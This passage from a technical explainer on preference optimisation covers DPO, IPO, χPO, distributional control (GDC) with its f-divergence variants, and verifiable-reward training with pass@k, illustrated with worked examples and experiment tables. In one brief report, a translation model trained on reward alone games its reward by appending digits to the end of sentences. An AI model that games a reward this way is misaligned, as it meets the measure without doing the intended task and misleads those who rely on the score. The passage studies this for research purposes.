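Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other. The step is weighted by σ(implicit reward of xl − implicit reward of xw), the probability that the current policy's implicit rewards give to the opposite preference. At the start this weight is 0.5 for every pair, because all implicit rewards are zero. At the posterior, the steps balance. People prefer D to A in 95% of comparisons, and each of these has a weight of about 0.05. The other 5% each have a weight of about 0.95, so their total effect is equal and opposite. Without the weights, training would keep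 raising D relative to A indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues found that an unweighted version could make the model's text degenerate.

### How the loss relates to variational inference

RLHF estimates a reward by maximum likelihood and then approximates the posterior by maximising the evidence lower bound. DPO keeps only the maximum likelihood step. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that, over many comparisons, DPO's average loss equals a constant plus an average KL divergence between people's choice probabilities and those that the implicit reward predicts. Each divergence compares two yes-or-no distributions for one pair of texts. The evidence lower bound contains KL(π‖π*), which compares distributions over all texts and averages over the policy's own output. A lower DPO loss therefore does not guarantee a higher J.

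DPO's inference step is exact by construction. For any policy π, multiplying π0(x) by exp(implicit reward/β) gives π(x), with Z = 1. Every policy is thus the exact posterior for its own implicit reward, so any error in a policy trained by DPO is an error in its fitted reward. In RLHF, errors can arise in both the reward model and the reinforcement learning.

The implicit reward matches people's real preferences only if their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons cover the outputs the model can produce, and the network can express the posterior. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the posterior must also make each preferred reply more probable than the rejected one. The four replies show that the derivation works without this condition. D has a higher reward than C, but the posterior at β = 1 gives D only 0.293 and C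 0.323, because C was three times as probable under the base model. D's log ratio still exceeds C's by 1, the correct reward gap. Yang and colleagues have identified a drawback of the target that both methods share: a strong penalty can leave the worse reply more probable if the base model favoured it. They add constraints to make the preferred reply more probable, which changes the target.

### Choices that do not follow Bradley–Terry

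The Bradley–Terry model places all replies on a single scale. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 90% of the time. No rewards can reproduce these choices. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three replies the same reward, and the target is the base model. DPO fails to capture these preferences in the same way as RLHF. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) that the two methods have the same target even when no rewards can reproduce people's choices, provided that RLHF uses the best-fitting reward and that this reward is finite.

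Even when the Bradley–Terry model fits annotators' choices, its reward may not be the one the developer intended. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) considers annotators who choose between two texts in proportion to the texts' probabilities under some distribution p. These choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with r(x) = log p(x), so the optimal policy is proportional to π0(x)·p(x)^(1/β). A developer who hoped to recover p would get this product instead. An experiment with a simulated annotator matched this prediction.

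The requirement that the reward be finite causes more trouble in practice. If people always prefer one reply to another, the Bradley–Terry model fits only with an infinite reward gap, and no value of β can offset that. The table shows the probability of the preferred reply when the base model gives each of two replies a probability of 0.5. The last two columns are for identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose as an alternative, with τ as the penalty weight.

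| People prefer it | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| 99% of the time | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| always | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

Preferences often look certain in the data even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one reply to another and three people judge the pair, all three choose the preferred one 51% of the time. With only one judgement per pair, every preference looks certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues simulated three replies with one comparison per pair, where all the comparisons fit a single ranking. DPO converged on always producing the top reply at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the base model when the penalty was strong.

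A reward model trained on the same data would also need infinite rewards to fit that data perfectly. In practice, developers regularise reward models and so underfit them, which keeps the rewards finite and the KL penalty effective. DPO lacks this accidental protection, although stopping training early restores some of it.

IPO replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with the probability that a reply beats a random reply from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. That probability cannot exceed 1. The target is again a posterior with the base model as prior, and the loss for a pair is

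( log( π(xw)/π0(xw) ) − log( π(xl)/π0(xl) ) − 1/(2τ) )²

The loss thus sets the same margin, 1/(2τ), for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that this overstates weak preferences and understates strong ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) argues that the margin may be too small to reverse the base model's ranking, so a policy with zero loss can still favour the rejected reply.

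*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) points out that adding a comparison in which one reply beats another can shrink the separation IPO gives them. Suppose the data rank reply 3 above reply 2 and reply 2 above reply 1. IPO then separates replies 1 and 3 by two margins. Adding the comparison in which reply 3 beats reply 1 reduces their separation to four-thirds of a margin. The smaller figure is correct under IPO's objective, since reply 3 beats a random reply 5/6 of the time and reply 1 does so 1/6 of the time, so the incomplete data had overstated the gap. IPO is therefore sensitive to the choice of pairs to compare, and human datasets rarely contain every pair.

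### Outputs that the comparisons leave out

The DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of two replies change relative to each other. Suppose people had compared only A and D from the four-reply example. At β = 1, the loss is lowest whenever D is about twice as probable as A. The posterior meets this condition by giving D 0.293 and A 0.146. A policy that gives D 0.02 and A 0.01 meets it equally well, however it divides the remaining 0.97 between B and C. Under that policy, the reply people prefer is less probable than in the base model.

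IPO has the same gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that it has a unique optimum when the comparisons cover every reply the base model can give, and show that it has infinitely many otherwise. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises both methods on this ground, because they control the ratio between two replies but not the policy's distance from the base model.

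Preferred replies do become less probable in real training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that the lost probability can move to replies with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it less safe. The paper traces the problem to pairs whose two replies have overly similar internal representations in the network. Removing the most similar pairs prevented the failure. Another common fix is to add a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred reply.

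Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak where data are scarce. If rewards range from 0 to R, the posterior can make a text up to exp(R/β) times as probable as it is under the base model. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 22,000 times. A single mistakenly high reward can therefore make a rare text dominate the policy's output.

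Their alternative, χPO, adds a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the average of the ratio π(x)/π0(x) instead of the average of its logarithm. The largest possible increase is then roughly 1 + R/β, or 11 in the same case. χPO changes the DPO loss only slightly. It replaces log z with z + log z, where z = π(x)/π0(x), and clips extreme values.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows the effect. The base model gives a safe reply half the time, two rare replies 5% each and a poor reply 40%. The true rewards are 0.5 for the safe reply, 1 for one of the rare replies and 0 for the rest. The data happen to contain neither rare reply, so the learner may assign the reward of 1 to the wrong one. If it does, the KL-penalised posterior at β = 0.1 gives that reply a probability of 0.94, and the average true reward falls from the base model's 0.30 to 0.03. The χPO target gives it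 0.26 and the safe reply 0.72, for an average of 0.36. Strengthening the KL penalty to β = 0.5 also helps, raising the average to 0.33, but it weakens the response to correct rewards.

Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, whereas for DPO it depends on the worst-covered policy the network can represent. The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the network can represent the χPO target. The required number of comparisons grows exponentially with the range of the reward. They also show that adding an imitation term to the DPO loss does not give the same guarantee for language models.

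They tested both methods by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, with these win rates:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. But χPO still works at settings that ruin DPO, which is useful when nobody knows the right β in advance.

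### Networks that cannot express the posterior

A network has far fewer adjustable weights than there are possible texts, so it cannot represent every posterior. When it cannot, DPO fits the closest implicit reward that the network can represent, where closeness depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with three replies whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The base model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, so making the first reply more probable makes the second less probable. Almost all the comparisons are between the first and third replies. People usually prefer the first, so DPO increases θ, which makes the second reply less probable even though it is the best. If β = 10 and the data contain no other pair, the average reward drops from 2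 to 1.97. Maximising J with the true rewards would decrease θ and raise the average to 2.02. The failure persists with unlimited data and perfect Bradley–Terry choices, so noise is not the cause. It does depend on the lopsided sampling, because DPO decreases θ when the data contain equal numbers of each pair.

Their fix, AuxDPO, adds auxiliary variables to the loss to account for the part of the reward that the network cannot express. In their language-model experiments, it predicted held-out human preferences better than DPO did. However, the contrast with RLHF somewhat favours RLHF because it assumes that RLHF has the true reward. A reward model trained on a limited number of the same lopsided comparisons would learn little about the second reply. The analysis also covers only policies that stay close to the base model.

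### The original experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues had used. In their most controlled test, GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs of several methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence from the base model, beating even PPO with direct access to the classifier. Since DPO and PPO had the same target, the difference reflects how closely each approached it. Ziegler and colleagues had measured a similar shortfall in their own policies.

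The researchers then trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates against human-written summaries were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. For dialogue, the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform its base model, so the experiments do not meaningfully compare DPO with PPO on that task.

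### Comparisons with online reinforcement learning

These early experiments trained DPO offline, on a fixed set of comparisons. PPO is online, meaning that it learns from text the current policy has just generated. Comparing them therefore mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of fresh data. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated these effects by running DPO both offline and online.

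Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and DPO learned from pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. For general instructions, a reward model scored several replies, and DPO learned from the best and the worst. Offline DPO used replies that the original model had written before training. Online DPO generated new replies at every step, and semi-online DPO waited a few steps between updates to the model that generated the replies. The comparison algorithm was GRPO, the group-based method from the previous section. The mathematics column gives accuracy, and the other two give scores on open-ended requests with GPT-4o as judge.

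| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Fresh data mattered much more than the choice of loss. Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on mathematics and by 23 on AlpacaEval. Online DPO and GRPO scored about the same on mathematics, where the standard errors exceed one point, and each led on one of the other tests. Updating the generator only every 100 steps still gave a score of 58.9 on mathematics, but the same interval made training on general instructions unstable.

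Limited coverage is a likely explanation. When a policy moves towards replies missing from a fixed dataset, nothing corrects its implicit rewards for them, whereas online training keeps comparing the policy's current replies. In these online runs, Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial fall in the probability of preferred replies, and adding a term to raise it did not help. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a small case in which online DPO reaches a higher true reward than both offline DPO and RLHF.

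Online DPO is less simple than the original DPO because something has to label the new pairs, in this case a reward model or an answer checker. Its connection to the posterior is also looser. The higher-scoring reply always wins, so the preferences are deterministic and the loss has no finite optimum. In some runs the researchers also replaced π0 in the loss with recent copies of the policy. If each round reached its target exactly, k rounds would multiply the base model by exp(r(x)/β) k times, which is the same as dividing β by k. On mathematics, keeping the original π0 made the replies more likely to collapse to very short ones.

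The experiments cover one 8-billion-parameter model, so they do not show whether the two losses still perform equally well at larger scales. DPO needs less memory, since each step trains on two replies per prompt, while GRPO trains on a whole group. Developers can also use the methods in sequence. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning and then with online DPO to improve their conversation and handling of instructions. In the DPO stage, the developers removed the models' reasoning before passing the replies to the reward model.

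## Distributional control: training towards stated proportions

RLHF and DPO infer their target from people's comparisons. In Generation with Distributional Control (GDC), which Khalifa and colleagues introduced in 2020, the user instead states properties that the model's output should have as a whole, for example that half of the biographies it writes are about women, or that every text is about sports. The target is the distribution closest to the base model that has these properties, and training moves the policy towards it.

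### The nearest distribution with the stated proportions

The user describes each property by a feature φ(x), a number computed from the text x. A yes-or-no feature is 1 if the text has the property and 0 otherwise, so its average over the model's output is the share of texts with the property. Statisticians call the average of a feature a moment, and the requirement that it equal some value μ is a moment constraint. For a yes-or-no feature, μ = 0.5 means that half the texts must have the property, while μ = 1 is a hard constraint because every text must have it.

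Many distributions satisfy a given set of constraints. Khalifa and colleagues choose the one with the smallest KL(p‖π0). For a single feature, minimising this divergence with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint gives a condition on every text:

log( p(x)/π0(x) ) = λ · φ(x) + constant

Exponentiating both sides gives

p(x) = π0(x) · exp(λ · φ(x)) / Z

With several features, the exponent is the sum λ1·φ1(x) + λ2·φ2(x) + …, and distributions of this form make up an exponential family. Texts with the same feature values keep the relative probabilities they had under the base model.

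To confirm that p is the nearest distribution, take any other distribution c that satisfies the constraint and split its divergence from the base model:

KL(c‖π0) = KL(c‖p) + λ · μ − log Z = KL(c‖p) + KL(p‖π0)

The second step holds because λ·μ − log Z is the same for every distribution with the required average, including p. Since KL(c‖p) is positive unless c equals p, every other candidate lies further from the base model.

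Suppose that 20% of the base model's texts have a feature and the user wants 50%. The target multiplies the probability of each text with the feature by exp(λ) before rescaling, so the two groups have weights 0.2·exp(λ) and 0.8. These are equal when exp(λ) = 4, which gives λ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and Z = 1.6. The divergence from the base model is

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.8) ≈ 0.22

in nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.

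KL-regularised training with a reward of 1 for the feature multiplies the same probabilities by exp(1/β), so it has the same target when β = 1/ln 4 ≈ 0.72. GDC calculates the coefficient from the stated proportion, whereas RLHF developers choose β and accept the proportion that results. At β = 0.1, 99.98% of texts would have the feature. If the base rate were 7.4% instead of 20%, β = 0.72 would give only about 24%.

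*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) repeats the argument of Khalifa and colleagues that reward maximisation cannot enforce a proportion. This is true without a KL penalty, but with one, the reward λ·φ(x) at β = 1 has exactly the target above. Korbak's thesis calls distribution matching strictly more general than RLHF. But any target p that gives every text some probability is also the target of a KL-regularised reward, namely β·log(p(x)/π0(x)). Distribution matching adds a choice of divergence, which makes it possible to aim at targets that forbid some texts.

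### Solving for the coefficients

With real features, nobody knows the base rates exactly, and features overlap, so raising the share of one changes the shares of others. Khalifa and colleagues therefore find the coefficients by importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution from samples of another. They draw texts x1 to xN from the base model and give each a weight wj = exp(λ·φ(xj)). The estimated average under the target is

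Σj wj · φ(xj) / Σj wj

In the example, about 200 of 1,000 texts would have the feature, and the estimate is 200·exp(λ) / (200·exp(λ) + 800). The texts stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts λ until the estimate is close enough to μ. The experiments used 20,000 texts. If a feature appeared in only a handful of them, its coefficient would be unreliable.

No finite λ can raise a feature's frequency from 20% to 100%. A value of 5 gives about 97%, and larger values come closer. When all the constraints are hard, Khalifa and colleagues use the filtered model instead of the exponential form. When some are hard and others are proportions, they cap the coefficients at large finite values and accept an approximation.

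### The distributional policy gradient

Once the coefficients have fixed the target, the next step is to train a policy that approximates it. Khalifa and colleagues minimise the forward KL, KL(p‖π), with a version of the distributional policy gradient, an algorithm that Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman published in 2019. The direction of the update is

Σx p(x) · ∇log π(x) = E[ ( p(x)/π(x) ) · ∇log π(x) ]

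where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights and E averages over texts from the policy. The left-hand side is ordinary imitation of texts drawn from the target. Since those texts are unavailable, the right-hand side substitutes the policy's own texts and corrects for their origin with the ratio p(x)/π(x).

Each training step samples a batch of texts from the policy π. For each text x, the code computes the weight π0(x)·exp(λ·φ(x))/π(x) and raises the text's log-probability in proportion to it. The code can leave out the normalising constant Z, which only changes the size of the step.

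At the start of the 20%-to-50% example, the policy equals the base model. Texts with the feature have a weight of 4/1.6 = 2.5, and the rest have 1/1.6 = 0.625. As the feature becomes more common, the weights converge to 1, which they reach at the target.

The update looks like reinforcement learning with p(x)/π(x) as the reward, but it can't increase the average reward, because this ratio averages 1 over texts sampled from π, for every policy π.

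### Variance and baselines

The weights can vary widely. Suppose a word appears in 1 of every 1,000 base-model texts and the target is for every text to contain it. At first, a text with the word has a weight of 1,000 and any other text has a weight of 0, and about 60% of batches of 512 texts would not contain the word.

Khalifa and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing texts from a separate proposal model, which starts as the base model. They replace the proposal with a copy of the policy whenever the policy's estimated divergence from the target falls below the proposal's. In tests with three words of different rarity, this sped up training, most for the rarest word.

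The updates remain noisy even when the policy matches the target. Every text then has a weight of 1, so each update raises the probability of whatever the policy happened to write, and these updates cancel only on average. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues address this by subtracting a baseline from every weight, a technique from reinforcement learning, where the baseline is usually the average reward. Here it is the average weight, which is 1, or Z if the code works with unnormalised probabilities. Subtracting it does not change the average update, because ∇log π(x) averages to zero over the policy's texts. In the example, the initial weights become 1.5 and −0.375. At the target, all the weights become zero, so the updates stop.

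Across ten tasks with GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), the baseline brought the policy closer to the target in nine and better satisfied the constraints in seven. With batches of 256 texts, training with the baseline took about a million samples before half of the outputs contained the word "amazing". Without the baseline, training never reached that proportion.

### How close GPT-2 came to the stated proportions

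Khalifa and colleagues tested control of proportions on a copy of GPT-2 small that they had fine-tuned on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. They judged whether a biography was about a woman by its share of female pronouns, and identified professions from word lists.

| Run | Requirement | Wanted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proportion | women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four proportions | science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
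| | art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| | sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| | business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Proportion and hard constraint | women | 50% | 7.4% | 31.9% |
| | sports | 100% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| Proportion and hard constraint | women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |
| | science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

Every proportion moved in the right direction, and the largest shortfalls were for the rarest features. Part of the gap for women may come from the target, because the search for λ stopped once the squared error was below 0.01. That allows an error of up to ten percentage points, so the target may have been closer to 40% than to 50%. This tolerance is too small to explain the 20-point shortfall for science in the second run.

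The researchers also tried 17 constraints on single texts, such as containing a given word, using a word from a topic list or having a positive tone. For these they could compare GDC with two forms of reinforcement learning, one using reward alone and the other the KL-penalised method of Ziegler and colleagues. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues repeated the comparison on six such tasks, and the table gives their results for two. Self-BLEU-5 measures overlap in wording between outputs, so lower values mean more variety.

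| Training | Contains "amazing" | KL from base | Self-BLEU-5 | Positive tone | KL from base | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0.82 | 17% | 0 | 0.81 |
| Reward alone | 100% | 78.4 | 0.96 | 100% | 80.1 | 0.95 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 82% | 5.9 | 0.88 | 98% | 6.0 | 0.91 |
| GDC | 65% | 5.1 | 0.87 | 59% | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| GDC with baseline | 69% | 4.7 | 0.87 | 60% | 1.9 | 0.87 |

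GDC kept more variety but broke the rule much more often. Its distance from the target was also larger than its violations alone would explain. A model that wrote positive texts 60% of the time, in the right relative proportions, would have a forward KL of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51. The trained model's forward KL was 1.67, down from 2.06 before training.

The comparison for positive tone is unfair to the KL-penalised method. Its code adjusted β to hold the divergence from the base model near 6 nats. But the filtered model for positive tone is only about 2 nats from the base model, and with a yes-or-no reward no value of β gives a more distant target. The controller therefore kept weakening the penalty, and the policy moved further from the base model than any possible target. For "amazing", the filtered model is about 6 nats away, so the setting was suitable. There the KL-penalised model satisfied the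 constraint more often than GDC, with almost the same variety, although GDC was still closer to the target in forward KL.

The same setting probably contributed to a more dramatic result in the original experiments. When the goal was very positive text, the KL-penalised model of Khalifa and colleagues produced one of two sentences in about 80% of 10,000 samples. One of the two sentences was "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!"

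To find out why GDC stopped short of full compliance, Khalifa and colleagues tried ordinary supervised training on texts drawn from the target distribution. They sampled a million texts from GPT-2, kept the roughly 4,600 that contained "amazing" and trained on most of them. The model that best predicted the held-out texts used the word in only 56% of its own texts, and compliance rose further only as the model began to memorise its training data. Noisy weights are therefore not the only obstacle, although a larger training set might have allowed higher compliance before memorisation began.

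### Other ways to measure the distance

If the network can represent the target exactly, every divergence is zero at the same place. If it cannot, different divergences favour different compromises. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, extended the policy gradient to a whole family of them. An f-divergence has the form

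D(π‖p) = Σx p(x) · f( π(x)/p(x) )

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = −log t gives the forward KL, and f(t) = t·log t gives the reverse KL. The family also includes total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average.

The gradient for any of these divergences is the average of f′(π(x)/p(x))·∇log π(x) over texts sampled from the policy, where f′ is the derivative of f, so each text effectively has a reward of −f′(π(x)/p(x)). For the reverse KL with an RLHF target, this is the usual KL-penalised policy gradient. The next table gives the rewards for texts that the policy generates too rarely, texts it generates too often and texts it should never generate. The rewards are shifted so that a text with the correct probability has a reward of zero.

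| Divergence | Target probability 1,000 times the policy's | Target probability a thousandth of the policy's | Forbidden by the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 999 | −1.0 | −1 |
| Reverse KL | 6.9 | −6.9 | −∞ |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 6.2 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

With forward KL, a single chance sample can have a huge influence on an update. Reverse KL penalises unwanted texts so heavily that the policy may end up producing only a few safe ones. With total variation, the rewards don't depend on the size of the error, so they stay large even when the policy is almost correct. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids all three problems.

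Go and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with all four divergences on the same targets. When the reward was a classifier's score for positive tone, training with reverse KL produced the most positive and least varied text. It reduced only reverse KL, while training with any of the other three reduced all four divergences. For single-word constraints, forward KL gave the worst results even when measured by forward KL. Reverse KL did best on biographies that had to mention science and be half about women, but its text was again less varied. In the experiments that compared compliance and variety, no other divergence beat Jensen–Shannon on both.

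They also repeated the training with a target that the network could represent exactly. Forward KL still lagged, which suggests that the cause is noise in training rather than a poor compromise forced by the network's limits. Larger batches narrowed the gap but did not close it. With reverse KL, variety dropped early and then recovered, so the network's limits probably cause much of the lasting loss of variety in the earlier runs. Dymetman describes later work with a related family, the α-divergences, which the next section covers.

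### Prompts, larger models and later uses

The first experiments had no prompts, so leaving out Z only rescaled the step. With prompts, Z varies between them, and leaving it out gives more influence to prompts for which the base model's replies already satisfy the rule. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) therefore estimates Z separately for each prompt from a batch of the policy's replies.

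In one test, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues trained a small translation model, T5, to write number words as digits, so that "two" became "2" in the French output. Their method raised the share of compliant translations from 0.6% to about 70%, with little loss of translation quality. Reinforcement learning with reward alone produced a model that obtained the reward by adding all the digits to the end of the sentence. The KL-penalised method barely changed the model. They also trained GPT-Neo to write Python functions that compile. Only 40% of its functions compiled before training, and the share rose without a loss of variety.

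Go and colleagues repeated their positive-tone experiment on versions of GPT-2 with up to 1.5 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Larger models scored higher with every divergence, but the ranking of the divergences mostly stayed the same. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025) uses the same exponential-form target for generative models in general. It offers one training loss that minimises a divergence to that target, and another that does not need the target's coefficients and directly penalises both missed proportions and distance from the base model. Kim and colleagues use the policy gradient to train a model whose outputs they then filter, as a later section explains.

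### The double dissociation argument

Korbak, Perez and Buckley use GDC to support their view that RLHF succeeds because of the divergence, not the reward. They call the argument a double dissociation: reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term, while KL minimisation works without reinforcement learning.

The argument refers to two different divergences. Plain reward training lacks KL(π‖π0), the divergence from the base model. GDC minimises KL(p‖π), the divergence from a target p that already favours the desired texts. Minimising KL(π‖π0) alone would leave the model unchanged. GDC works because the factor exp(λ·φ(x)) in p scores texts as a reward would, so its success does not show that a model can improve without such a score.

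A defender could reply that RLHF also minimises the distance to a target, by the identity for J, and that removing the penalty removes the target. This is a better argument, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that a definite target with plenty of variety is useful. It does not show that every policy trained on reward alone must collapse, and the penalty-free recipes for mathematics and code are counterexamples. If the reward is yes or no, the filtered model also earns the maximum reward, so the objective allows variety but does not reward it.

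Nor does minimising a KL divergence always preserve variety or earlier abilities. The KL-penalised model that kept repeating two sentences had a KL term. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a related result for training that adds a forward KL penalty, KL(π0‖π), to reward maximisation. It considers a model that chooses among several strategies for solving a problem. If the best one earns at least Δ more than any other, the others together keep a probability of at most

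β · (1 − π0(best)) / Δ

With β = 0.01, Δ = 1 and a base probability of 0.2 for the best strategy, this is 0.8%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning also minimises a forward KL, with the new examples as the target. Lambert explains how such fine-tuning can take probability away from what the model already knew, while reinforcement learning may leave that knowledge intact. GDC protects earlier abilities because its target, unlike a set of new examples, includes the base model.

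The experiments also don't fully support the claim that matching works well, which the argument relies on. After GDC training, 30% to 50% of outputs often still violated a rule that all of them should have followed, and one of the comparisons that favoured GDC used a poor setting for the competing method.

Later work combines the two approaches. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) adds a distribution-matching loss to GRPO. For each group of replies to a prompt, the loss compares the policy's relative probabilities with those of a target based on the rewards, so that good replies keep a share of the probability while GRPO raises the average reward. More variety does not always help, however. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* compared penalties towards the base model on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL. The paper suggests this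 is because forward KL kept the output more random than was useful for mathematical reasoning.

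## Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, and the loss of diversity

In mathematics and programming, a program can often replace the human judgments used in RLHF. It compares an answer with the known one, runs code against a set of tests, or passes a formal proof to a proof checker. It returns 1 if the output is correct and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on these scores, usually with GRPO or one of its variants. The trained models solve more problems at the first attempt, but their attempts at a given problem tend to resemble one another. When both models get enough attempts at each problem, the trained model can solve fewer problems than the base model. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of diversity comes from the target distribution, the divergence that training minimises, or the way training moves probabilities.

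### Measuring accuracy and coverage

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. To estimate it, evaluators generate n outputs, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. With four outputs, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

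Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves each of them in 20% of attempts, while the trained model always solves one and never solves the other. The trained model has the higher pass@1, 0.5 to 0.2, but the base model has the higher pass@4, 0.59 to 0.5, and the higher pass@16, 0.97 to 0.5.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossing in 2025. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reports their finding that, as k grows, the base model's pass@k eventually exceeds that of the RLVR-trained model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the pattern held across algorithms, model families and task types.

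A model that has memorised one correct proof scores 1 on pass@k for every k, so pass@k does not measure variety among correct answers. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured this variety directly, using eight samples per problem from Qwen-2.5 models. In one comparison, GRPO lowered all three diversity measures on all six mathematics benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a measure of distinct wording fell from 0.45 to 0.29.

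### The target as β approaches zero

With a right-or-wrong reward, the average reward is the share of outputs that are correct. Any policy that produces only correct outputs earns the maximum of 1, however it divides its probability among them. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are correct. The filtered model gives those three probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and earns the same average reward as a policy that produces the first output every time.

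Policies that are always correct earn the same reward, but a KL penalty favours the filtered model because it is the closest of them to the base model. Its KL divergence from the base model is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, compared with ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for the repetitive policy.

With a reward of 1 or 0, the target of KL-regularised training multiplies the probability of every correct text by the same factor, exp(1/β), before rescaling. As β falls, the wrong texts' share shrinks towards zero and the target approaches the filtered model. Dymetman proves this convergence in forward KL:

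KL(filtered model‖target) = −log μ

where μ, the validity rate, is the share of correct outputs under the target. In the five-output example, μ is 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99995 at β = 0.1, so the divergence falls from 0.31 to about 0.00005.

The reverse divergence, KL(π‖filtered model), is infinite for every standard language model, as the first section explained, and also for the target itself at every positive β. A developer therefore cannot train towards the filtered model by minimising reverse KL, because the objective would be infinite for every policy the network can represent and could not rank them.

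For any other policy, the filtered model scores higher on the regularised objective J when β is positive and small enough. At β = 0 the tie returns, so setting β to zero does not solve the problem.

### What a value of β means

Let A be the base model's validity rate. Summing the target over the correct texts gives

μ = A · exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A · exp(1/β))

and solving for β gives

1/β = log( μ/(1 − μ) ) − log( A/(1 − A) )

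So 1/β is the amount by which the target raises the log-odds of a correct output. The KL cost, which is the target's divergence from the base model, is

KL(target‖π0) = μ · log(μ/A) + (1 − μ) · log( (1 − μ)/(1 − A) )

| Base validity A | Target validity μ | β | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | infinite | 0 |
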